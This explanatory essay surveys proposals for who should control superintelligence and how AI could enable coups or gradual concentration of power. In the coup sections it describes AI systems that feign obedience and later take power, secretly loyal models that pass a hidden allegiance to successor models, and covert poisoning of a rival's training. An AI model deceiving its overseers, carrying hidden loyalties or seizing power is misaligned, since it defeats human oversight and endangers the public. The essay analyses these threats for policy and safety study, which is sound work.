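Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led effort in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, with the leading laboratories working for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. He thought it absurd to leave such a weapon to a start-up. He argued that a private company could not protect its models from Chinese intelligence and that its chief executive would not answer to any elected official. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum).

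Official advice soon followed similar lines. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the race, but left development to private companies.

Under a national project, the president and the armed forces would hold the technology, subject to the usual constitutional checks. Congress would control the budget, judges could rule on how the government used the system, and voters could replace the president. The next section covers whether these checks would survive an AI system that could do the work of soldiers and officials.

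Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would not wait for such a project to succeed. They imagine the government sending chips and researchers to a compound in the American desert, which satellites could easily observe and missiles could hit. Many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals. If the project's stated purpose was a monopoly on superintelligence, China would have to either accept permanent inferiority or attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect extreme escalation to be the typical result.

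Aschenbrenner answered that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work and let Washington offer China a deal from a strong position. A defender could add that private development would not avoid the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call the largest companies' efforts several "AI Manhattan Projects", and those data centres are also visible to satellites. But a government that announced a bid for global supremacy would make its intentions unmistakable in a way that a company selling software does not.

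### A coalition of democracies

Amodei wants a group of countries to lead, rather than one. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argued that democracies needed to develop powerful AI before authoritarian states did. The fullest version of his plan is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. Members of the coalition would freely share advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and jointly deny both to adversaries. They would also agree on compatible safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, and share AI's economic benefits.

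His argument depends on how much power he expects AI to provide. He imagines a data centre containing the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, of whom 10 million each could work on military strategy, drone production and weapons research. He also thinks AI could make repression permanent. If both are true, it matters greatly whether the strongest countries are democracies.

Companies would continue to build the technology, and each member state would regulate its own companies. Amodei does not want to trust either companies or governments completely. He proposes legal limits on how governments may use AI against their own citizens, and he cites the East India Company as a firm that took on the powers of a state. But the coalition would have little authority, because every member would keep full control over its own affairs. If an American president broke the coalition's rules, the other members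 could protest or leave.

Sharing would not make the members equal either. American companies design most of the chips and train most of the frontier models, so a smaller ally would depend on decisions made in Washington and California. A few allies would have some leverage, because Taiwan makes the chips and the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for producing them.

The plan's greatest weakness is its effect on the countries left outside. A country that cannot buy advanced chips has a reason to build its own, to smuggle or steal them, or to threaten Taiwan. Amodei replies that the coalition would begin with democracies, then admit less natural partners that met its standards, and ideally include the whole world. In his view, outsiders would join because membership would be so valuable. This might work for a middle-sized country that was undecided between the two sides. It is much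 less likely to work for China, whose government would have to change how it rules because members must reject AI-powered repression. Amodei accepts that some regimes may never join, and says the coalition would then be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them.

He says American export controls are a major reason for the country's lead in AI, but does not estimate how large their effect has been. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, discussed in a later section, because it competes with the Chinese companies that the controls restrict.

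### What China says it wants

China's government opposes plans of this kind. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development and to unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain, a description that fits American chip controls. It also called for the United Nations to discuss an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters.

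Equal rights to develop AI would not prevent anyone from building superintelligence first, so a government can consistently demand them and still hope to come first. China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and called for closer cooperation between civilian and military research. These documents deal with AI in general and don't specify who should control a superintelligent system, beyond the principle that humans should.

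American advocates of racing often claim to know more about China's aims than its published policies show. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, wrote that China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". China's 2017 AI plan does cover surveillance, but it also covers farming and manufacturing, so the "full stop" is wrong. Published policy cannot rule out a secret attempt at dominance by China or the United States. It does show that China's government has publicly committed to international institutions, and other countries could test that commitment by negotiating.

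### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect no country to trust another's promises, so they base their plan on threats. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this plan, no state would try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

The sabotage could begin with spies finding out what a rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then secretly tamper with its training data or degrade the training process so that the finished model performed poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If covert sabotage failed, the attackers could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or nearby power plants. The next step would be a missile strike on the data centre,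 although Hendrycks and colleagues think it would probably be unnecessary. After that, the attackers could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

They argue that the defender could do little about it. No above-ground data centre can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars and remain exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. A rival could also sabotage it during construction. For these reasons they believe that this kind of deterrence already exists and that governments only need to recognise it.

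Several great powers would therefore hold advanced AI, and each would check the others. They would still compete to use AI in their economies and armies, but would cooperate to keep the most dangerous systems from terrorists. One advantage of the plan is that it works with governments as they are. It also addresses the risk of a country losing control of its own AI, because rivals would have as much reason to stop a reckless project as a hostile one.

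The nuclear comparison fails on timing because a country can retaliate for a nuclear attack after the missiles have landed, but sabotage works only before the rival finishes. The saboteur therefore has to know how close the rival is. Satellites can find a large new data centre, but they cannot detect better algorithms running on chips already installed, and such algorithms could drive an intelligence explosion. A government might wait too long for clear evidence, or act on weak evidence and attack a nuclear power over a false alarm. AI could also make such a crisis harder to manage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that it might reveal the positions of nuclear submarines and leave leaders less time to decide, making each side fear losing its weapons to a first strike.

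To reduce the risk of accidents, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings about which actions would provoke which response, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what goes on inside the centres. These measures are sensible, but they weaken one of the plan's attractions, which is that it supposedly needs no lengthy negotiations. They even suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Governments able to negotiate and verify all this might also be able to agree on direct limits to AI development.

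Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, but they do not explain who should control it when the stalemate ends.

### A jointly owned project

Countries could also build superintelligence together. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, where each member state has one vote and richer members pay more. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, whose work on concentrated power appears earlier, instead suggested Intelsat, which governments created in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Each government's share of the votes reflected its investment, and the United States began with about 61%.

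If an international AI project used CERN's rules, a group of small countries could outvote the United States, which would therefore be unlikely to contribute its best AI. Intelsat's rules gave the leading country a reason to join, but also left it in charge for years. Outsiders might see little difference between an AI project with similar rules and the American national project, apart from the additional shareholders.

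In either case, the member governments would hold the technology and check its use through their votes. The appeal is that no member would need to race against the project or sabotage it. In the game described earlier, both countries do better when neither races than when both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore see cooperation as the way to get most of the benefits of AGI at much less risk, though they do not commit to a single shared laboratory.

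Past international projects give some grounds for doubt. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international authority. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until inspections were working, the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. Intelsat succeeded commercially, but the Soviet Union stayed out and launched a competing organisation in 1971. CERN has avoided such conflicts partly because it publishes its results and has nothing to do with weapons, neither of which would be true of a superintelligence project.

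Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI" only briefly, treating it as a form of monopoly that has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project. They object to a voluntary moratorium because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The same objection applies to a "CERN for AI". Supporters can reply that frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers, so cheating would be harder to hide than with ordinary software. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track where advanced chips are to keep them from terrorists, and inspectors could use the same records to enforce a treaty.

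If the project succeeded in including every major power, it would be close to a singleton. No outside rival could then correct it if a few governments took over its council.

### Superintelligence for every individual

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects central control. In a July 2025 letter he promised "personal superintelligence for everyone", an assistant that would know its users well and help them pursue their own aims. By contrast, he said, others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to automate all valuable work and have people live on a dole. A month earlier, Altman had written in *The Gentle Singularity* that once researchers had solved how to align AI with human aims, the goal should be to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country.

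Altman's aim goes back to the "individual empowerment" of his 2015 email. Brockman explained the reasoning in 2016, answering questions from *Wired* that appear in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check, though he did not claim to have all the answers. The argument is plausible for dangers such as fraud, where honest people's assistants could detect the lies of dishonest ones. It is less convincing where attack is much easier than defence, since a million well-meaning assistants might not stop one person from releasing a virus.

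Meta is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, and Zuckerberg personally controls a majority of its shareholder votes. A user of his personal superintelligence would have access to a service on Meta's machines, and Meta could change, monitor or withdraw that service. It could also keep a stronger version for itself. OpenAI could do the same, since it rents much of its compute but decides which models the public may use. Sutskever's old distinction fits both companies, which offer to share the fruits of AI while keeping control of how it works.

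The best reply is that competition would protect users. Someone unhappy with Meta's assistant could switch to OpenAI's or Google's, as many business customers have switched to Anthropic's. This works as long as several companies have models of similar quality and users can switch without losing years of personal data. It would stop working if one developer pulled far ahead, which is when people would need protection most. Releasing open weights or building public computing centres would give people more independence than a subscription does, but Zuckerberg wrote in the same letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

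### The plans compared

China's position appears in the last row, although it is a set of principles for governing AI and not a plan to build superintelligence.

| Plan | Who would hold it | What would check the holder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The US government, with companies as contractors | Congress, courts and elections | Rivals may attack it, and AI could weaken the domestic checks |
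| Coalition of democracies | Companies in member states | National laws and pressure from allies | Excluded countries have a reason to race |
| Deterrence | Several great powers | The threat of sabotage | It needs early and accurate warning, and a mistake could start a war |
| Joint project | Member governments together | Votes among the members | A major power may stay out, and success leaves no outside rival |
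| Personal superintelligence | Users have access, companies own the machines | Competition and whatever rules governments set | The owner can withdraw access or keep better models |
| China's stated position | Every state may develop its own | International rules, mostly still unwritten | Nothing in it stops the leading state from dominating |

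## How could a small group use AI to seize a state?

A coup is an illegal seizure of a state by a small group, usually from inside its army or government. In an AI-enabled coup, AI would do the work for which such groups have always needed other people. No such coup is known to have happened, so the argument that one could is a forecast. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make that argument most fully in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They wrote that AI was still too limited to help plotters much, but they were concerned about later systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Whether such systems would make coups easier depends on why coups are hard now.

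### Why plotters need other people

There were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to a count that Forethought cites, but very few were in mature democracies. In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, the head of state removes the courts, legislators and officials who limit his power. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson gives Venezuela as the clearest example of an executive coup. It had been a healthy democracy for decades and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020, but it is hard to say which day the coup happened.

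Military coups can succeed with very few soldiers. Ten were enough in Ghana in 1981. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain such results using data on 471 coup attempts and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, meaning that each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. He rejects the views that it is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, in which officers back the side they prefer.

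Suppose an officer prefers the government to the plotters. He values the outcome at 2 if he and his colleagues all stay loyal, at 1 if they all join the coup, and at 0 if he and his colleagues end up on opposite sides. If he thinks his colleagues will join with probability *p*, joining is worth *p* to him and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *p*). He should join once *p* is above two thirds, even though he prefers the government. A few plotters can therefore win if they convince everyone else that they have already won, which is why they so often start by capturing a radio station.

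The theory also explains why most coups involve little bloodshed. Officers told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. And it explains why coups are so rare in countries like the United States, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect each other to be. Anyone who proposed a coup there would expect his colleagues to arrest him.

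Singh's theory probably leaves out too much. The historian Danny Orbach points out in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers seized much of central Tokyo and seemed to be winning over the army's leaders until the emperor ordered the army to crush them. Hardly anyone would disobey the emperor, because they considered him divine. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a television station and announced their victory, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the public by phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. So plotters have to overcome people's beliefs about who has the right to rule as well as their guesses about who will win, whereas machines would have beliefs about the right to rule only if somebody trained them to.

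### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose each person a plot needs has a 5% chance of exposing it or refusing to take part, and each decides independently. A plot that needs 100 people then has about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of going unopposed, while one that needs five has about a 77% chance (0.95^5). If AI could do the work of the other 95 people, the plot would be about 130 times as likely to go unopposed.

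Singh's work suggests that people watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose instead that the army's mood favours the coup half the time. Each person then has a 1% chance of refusing when it does and a 9% chance when it doesn't, so the average is still 5%.

| People needed | Unopposed if each decides independently | Unopposed if all respond to the same mood |
|---|---|---|
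| 5 | 77% | 79% |
| 20 | 36% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 18% |

The 100-person plot is now thirty times as likely to go unopposed as before, while the five-person plot's chance hardly changes. The smaller plot is still more likely to go unopposed, but only by a factor of about four. The calculation also omits other factors: plotters choose recruits they trust, one refusal may not stop a coup, and courts or crowds may resist a plot that no insider has betrayed.

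If copies of a single AI model take over the work of 95 people, they too will tend to obey or refuse together. They add something like one decision to the plot instead of 95, so a great deal depends on whom the model obeys. If the model refused half of the time, the five-person plot would go unopposed about 39% of the time. If it always refused, the plotters would have to find 95 people after all.

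### Machines that openly obey one leader

In 1973 President Nixon ordered the US Justice Department to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Its two most senior officials left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but by then the country knew what Nixon had demanded. Forethought fears that a future leader could replace such officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him and would not resign or talk to the press. If AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could also run millions or even billions of copies. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee.

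This would matter most in the armed forces. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for checking that the instructions are legal. If designers replaced the operators but still built the AI to follow instructions, nobody would check whether they were legal. A president could argue that robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army loyal to the president would clearly violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text forbids it. In Davidson's scenario, the president uses very little violence. He ignores the checks on his power, sends robots to clear away protesters and dismisses officials who object, until it is obvious that nobody can stop him.

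AI workers would also make it easier to stay in power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to give way to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with its rule. A general strike would have much less effect on a ruler whose machines could keep the economy running.

A head of state is in the best position to obtain such loyalty, because he can demand it openly. The argument's most doubtful assumption is that a democracy would let him have it. Legislators, judges and officers would see the danger before the robots were deployed, and some would fight it. Forethought replies that a democracy might make the decision during a confrontation with a foreign power, when warnings about a coup would seem speculative and delay dangerous.

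A safe alternative would also be difficult to write. Somebody would have to decide what an armed robot should do when the president and the supreme court disagree about what the law requires. If it refuses whenever an order might be illegal, it would be useless in a war, but if it accepts its commander's word, a president with a good lawyer or AI adviser could persuade it to help with a coup. Human soldiers face the same problem, but they usually know more about what is going on around them and are harder to fool.

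### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve its users while working for someone else. Like a human spy, it would look for ways to help its master, even in situations nobody had foreseen. A backdoor is more limited, because it makes a model misbehave only on a few inputs chosen in advance.

A loyalty built into an AI model could spread by itself, without the one-by-one recruitment a spy ring needs. Forethought imagines a chief executive who has replaced most of his researchers with AI systems and orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to the one after it, and eventually defence companies use the descendants of these systems to design weapons for the army. The army may inspect the weapons thoroughly and find nothing, because the tampering took place long before it bought them.

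The heads of AI companies could most easily use AI to seize a state because they control how their models are trained. A government official in charge of an AI project would have similar opportunities, and a foreign state might manage it with agents inside an AI company.

Experiments support only the first part of this scenario. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. But Forethought describes the deception that researchers could train into models in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. Producing it also takes a lot of technical work, so it would have been very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. In one experiment that Forethought cites, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only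 question the model failed.

The forecast therefore holds only if concealment improves faster than detection, which Forethought concedes is not certain. The plotter would do best if his company were far ahead of everyone else, because outside auditors would then have only weaker AI to help them. Even so, the AI's loyalty to him would have to survive every later round of training and testing, and a single discovery might expose him. He would also need to replace nearly all of his researchers before he began, and they might well ask why he was replacing them.

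### Having the best AI to oneself

A small group might gain an advantage by having powerful AI that nobody else could use. If everyone had equally capable AI, the advantages would roughly cancel out. Forethought expects access to become more unequal, partly because fewer companies will be able to afford the best models. Access may also narrow within each company. Researchers currently need the strongest models to do their jobs, but once AI can do the research, a chief executive could restrict those models to himself and a few others and justify this as a security measure.

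The group could use its AI to plan political campaigns, find gaps in the law, break into computers or design weapons. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, and Forethought's estimates imply that one company's AI might do more of this work than all of them combined. The main risk comes from company executives and the officials who oversee them, including heads of state, who could demand access to the AI on national security grounds.

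It is much less clear that better thinking would give them control of a country. Davidson told AXRP that he was surprised by how persuasive AI had become. In one experiment, University of Zurich researchers had AI systems argue with people on Reddit, and the systems apparently performed close to the level of the best human debaters. But the researchers had not told the users that they were arguing with AI, and the study will probably remain unpublished. Davidson expects strategic planning to improve later than programming or mathematics. People can test whether a program works, but it may take years to find out whether a political plan was any good, and even then luck may have decided the result.

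The group would also need a way to carry out its plan. Davidson thinks the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to get advice on how to place loyal AI systems in the government and the army. If the group cannot place them there, it needs its own weapons. Forethought argues that AI could design and manufacture these so quickly, and with so few human workers, that nobody would notice in time. This is the most speculative part of the case, because factories need land, materials and electricity, and some of their suppliers and neighbours would be people who might notice.

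### Presidents, generals and chief executives

A head of state would need the least new technology. He already has legal authority over the army and the civil service, and he can start by appointing supporters and weakening courts, as leaders have done in Venezuela and Hungary. AI would replace the officials who might still refuse his orders. He would not need to make the AI secretly loyal to him, because he could openly say that it ought to obey him.

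Generals command troops, but in a mature democracy few troops would follow them into a coup. Generals also have less influence than a president or a chief executive over what an AI system is trained to do. Forethought suggests that they could instead exploit an army's dependence on AI advice. In one of its scenarios, a group of officers takes control of the system that most of the army consults and uses it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. The system would serve the same purpose as a captured radio station in Singh's theory. But other officers could still telephone one another, so the scenario works only if they trust the system more than their colleagues.

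Company leaders control how AI is built but have no authority over an army. There is little precedent for a coup by a company. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power, and he gave AXRP two reasons. The weapons need soldiers, whom the state trains, and several manufacturers would have to conspire because no single one makes everything. Autonomous weapons could remove the first obstacle, and reliance on a single AI developer could remove the second. The closest precedents are of limited use. An American fruit company once arranged a coup in a poor country but relied on soldiers to carry it out. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran a Russian mercenary company, marched towards Moscow in 2023 and then gave up.

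Of the three, the head of state is the most plausible perpetrator, because his path requires the fewest unprecedented events. The danger would be greater if one person had both the president's authority and the company's control over training, which is a serious argument against the national project described earlier. Forethought recommends that governments avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

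### Slow armies, courts and the spread of AI

Armies take years to adopt new equipment, and they are cautious about weapons that choose their own targets. Forethought answers that a plotter needs only part of the army. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested that 10% of the machines might be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. That works if the rest of the army consists of such machines, but if it consists of people, many may resist, as people did in Turkey. Slow adoption would therefore give a democracy real protection, though a war could quickly end the delay.

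Courts and political opponents would also respond. A government could sue an AI company that had become too powerful, break it up or seize its data centres. Forethought notes that complex competition cases often take many years, and that a company could hide its strength behind subsidiaries and use its money to delay new laws. These are good reasons to doubt that lawsuits would keep up with very rapid progress in AI, but weaker reasons to expect a government to do nothing in an emergency, when it could send police or soldiers. Courts would find it harder to stop a president who controlled those forces.

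A stronger objection to exclusive access is that AI capabilities spread. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, so a less wealthy developer could often match the best models one or two years later. The number of groups training models near the frontier has also risen, from four before 2020 to more than twenty since. Leads have usually been short, as an earlier section showed, but a short lead might be enough if AI research accelerated sharply. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI took over its own research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. This is one researcher's forecast, and it depends on a feedback loop that has not yet been shown to sustain itself.

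In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. It gave access to its own staff, a few customers, and partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that the partners could repair their systems first. Some people concluded that coups had become more plausible, because a smaller group could now disrupt important networks at a critical moment. But disrupting networks is much easier than taking power. A hacker can shut down an army's computers without gaining the obedience of its soldiers. Hacking could bring an army under his control only if it were made up of autonomous machines, and no country has such an army yet.

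Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, which makes this kind of attack harder. It also let a private company, Anthropic, decide which institutions could protect themselves first. Anthropic may have chosen well, but a country left off the list would have had no way to appeal. If companies routinely make such decisions, anyone planning a coup will have good reason to threaten, bribe or infiltrate them.

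### Could a plotter trust the AI?

The risk that AI might turn on its owner could deter a president only if he knew that his robots were unreliable. But a system that was waiting for its chance would try to seem obedient, and Davidson told AXRP that he thinks a president could easily be fooled. The coup might succeed at first, and the AI might remove the president later.

Some people conclude that preventing coups could do harm. Suppose a human dictatorship would destroy 10% of the value of the future, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and a successful coup would remove the risk of an AI takeover. The coup would then do less expected harm than leaving that risk in place if the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%.

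A coup might not remove the danger of AI seizing power. The plotter has to give AI a great deal of power, and he cannot ask many people to watch over it because most people oppose him. If the AI hands power back to him, it was probably obedient and would have been fairly safe without the coup. A disobedient AI could use the coup to take power for itself, perhaps keeping him as a figurehead while he was useful. In an extreme case, AI has a 20% chance of being disobedient and, if it is, seizes power with or without a coup. The expected loss without a coup is then 20% of the future's value. If a coup loses 10% of that value in the other 80% of cases, the total expected loss rises to 28%.

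## Could power concentrate without a coup, and could it be reversed?

A small group could come to control a country without breaking any law. If a few owners of AI gradually became the government's main source of money, weapons and advice, they would not need a coup, and elections could continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined an America in which nobody has a job, the candidate who offers the best handouts wins, and a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy. She said that if AI never advanced beyond its present level, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, of the kind that has happened before.

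### When rulers stop needing workers

People influence governments and companies partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that being needed may matter more, because it works even on dictators. The autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan invested in schools because they needed skilled workers, and about two generations later both countries were democracies.

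About 60% of American output goes to workers, and consumers have money to spend mainly because they work. If AI did the work instead, most of that money would go to the AI's owners. The state would collect its taxes from them, and it could replace many of its police and soldiers with machines. Citizens would still have their votes, but the government would have much less to lose by ignoring them. Hadshar points out that labour is unusual because nobody can seize it. A government can confiscate a farm, but if it locks up the farmer, it needs someone else to work the land.

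Carvalho describes three ways in which AI could amplify this loss of influence. First, governments afraid of falling behind exempt AI companies from regulations and shield them from competition. The companies use their cheap capital to buy suppliers. They can also raise prices, because a customer that has dismissed its staff and reorganised around one company's AI will find it hard to refuse. Second, owners who don't depend on workers lose their reason to support public education, welfare or democracy. Third, workers may stop learning difficult skills because they expect machines to outdo them, and so become easier to replace. Carvalho calls all this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

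*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the incentives of owners and rulers. A government that earned nothing from educated citizens, for example, would have little reason to pay for schools, even though many parents would still want a human to teach their children. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power even without a selfish elite. In their account, companies and ministries that hand decisions to AI do better than those that don't, and eventually the people nominally in charge are approving advice they cannot evaluate. Power might then pass to the AI systems, and the owners could lose it along with everyone else.

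These accounts depend on monopoly to different degrees. Carvalho's AI companies can squeeze their customers only if rivals cannot easily match them. He thought this condition was less certain to hold after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. But workers could lose their leverage even if AI were cheap and available to everyone, because thousands of employers could each use it to replace their staff.

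They also disagree about whether the state would be rich. Drago and Laine expect taxes from AI companies to fund it. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow its food and clean its house. The family no longer sells anything, so there are no transactions to tax, and the state could run out of money when unemployed people most needed its help.

### The oil-state comparison

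Some states already get much of their income without relying on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them depend on oil. Drago and Laine argue that AI would give every government similar incentives, and that these would be stronger than in oil states, which still need people to run their economies and armies.

Oil states treat their citizens very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned just over $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty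 while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference mainly to fear, because a ruler who faces a credible threat of revolt has a reason to share.

Norway did better than either. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. This finding is more encouraging than Drago and Laine allow, because the United States and its main allies were also democracies before they had advanced AI. They reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that freedom declined around the world in each of the 19 years to 2024.

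Even so, Norway is an easier case than the one they fear. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and the rest comes from an economy in which people still work. Norwegians can strike, and they staff the police and the army. Oman's rulers likewise had to worry about revolt partly because human soldiers might refuse to put one down. Oil states show what can happen when a government depends less on taxing its people, but no country has yet stopped needing its people as workers and soldiers.

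Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A sharp rise in the share of revenue from AI companies would be a warning sign. This test would miss Carvalho's self-sufficient family, whose robots would never appear in the tax records.

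### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also dominate if its economy grew faster than all the others for long enough. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) considers whether the country leading in AI could eventually produce over 99% of the world's output.

Let *s* be the leader's share of world output, *g* its yearly growth and *h* the growth of everyone else. The leader's output divided by everyone else's is *s*/(1 − *s*), and each year this ratio multiplies by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*). A leader that starts with 1% has a ratio of 1 to 99. To reach 99% of world output it needs a ratio of 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times as large. The number of years it needs is therefore

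ln(9,801) / ln[(1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)]

If the leader doubles its output every year while everyone else grows by 3%, this takes about 14 years. If the leader grows by 30% a year, this takes about 40 years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) calls growth explosive when the whole world economy grows by more than 30% a year.

According to Hadshar, no company today earns as much as 1% of world output and no country earns more than a quarter, so the table starts from those two shares.

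| Starting share | Leader's yearly growth | Everyone else's growth | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 3% | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1% | 30% | 3% | 19.7 | 39.5 |
| 25% | 100% | 3% | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| 25% | 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 24.5 |
| 25% | 30% | 20% | 13.7 | 71.1 |

The formula assumes nothing gets in the way of growth. In the first row, the leader's economy grows nearly 15,000-fold, and the world economy ends up about 150 times its present size. That growth would require new mines, power stations and robot factories, and a shortage of any one input could slow the rest. Space has far more energy, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the earth. But Davidson thinks a country could use space to become dominant only if a modest lead on earth let it claim nearly all the resources in space. Otherwise, space could only prolong dominance the country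 already had.

Trade would also help the others keep up. When the leader sells AI services, its customers become more productive. The last row of the table shows how much longer the process takes if they grow by 20% a year. The leader could refuse to sell, but it would then lose the income and have to make more things for itself. Changes in prices would also hurt the leader. If robots made cars extremely cheap, land and minerals would become expensive by comparison, and foreigners own most of those.

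The political obstacles are probably the greatest. Other governments could tax the leader's factories on their territory, cut off its chips or attack its data centres, and they would have years to do it even in the fastest scenario. In a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, one participant argued that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, because a company staffed by AI would have no human employees to leak its secrets. The participant assumed that nobody would attack the country or impose a very strong trade embargo, but rivals would have strong reasons to do both.

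Davidson thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports and together outgrow the authoritarian countries, although he is unsure whether the leader would make the effort. He considers it less likely, but still "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the world. A company would first have to keep its own government from taxing away or confiscating its gains.

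### Controlling what people know

Almost nobody wants a few people to rule everyone else. Most of the powerful don't want it either, since they might lose out to a rival. But Hadshar fears that people might not understand what was happening in time to cooperate to prevent it. Technology could change the economy several times between elections, and those who benefited could deliberately confuse everyone else.

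In her fictional scenario, the president tries to block a merger of two AI companies that would together control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. A government council's economic models, which run on one of the companies' AI, predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers, most of which come from the same two companies, and the advisers argue that the merger is in the national interest. The president's proposal quietly fails. Carvalho describes a cruder form of control, in which a company secretly weakens or misdirects the AI it sells to people it dislikes. The victims might suspect sabotage but struggle to prove it.

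Both stories work only if there are few independent sources of advice. If several developers had comparable models, each would have a reason to expose the others' biases, and journalists could ask every model the same question. Controlling information is therefore a more plausible way to strengthen power that is already concentrated than to concentrate it in the first place.

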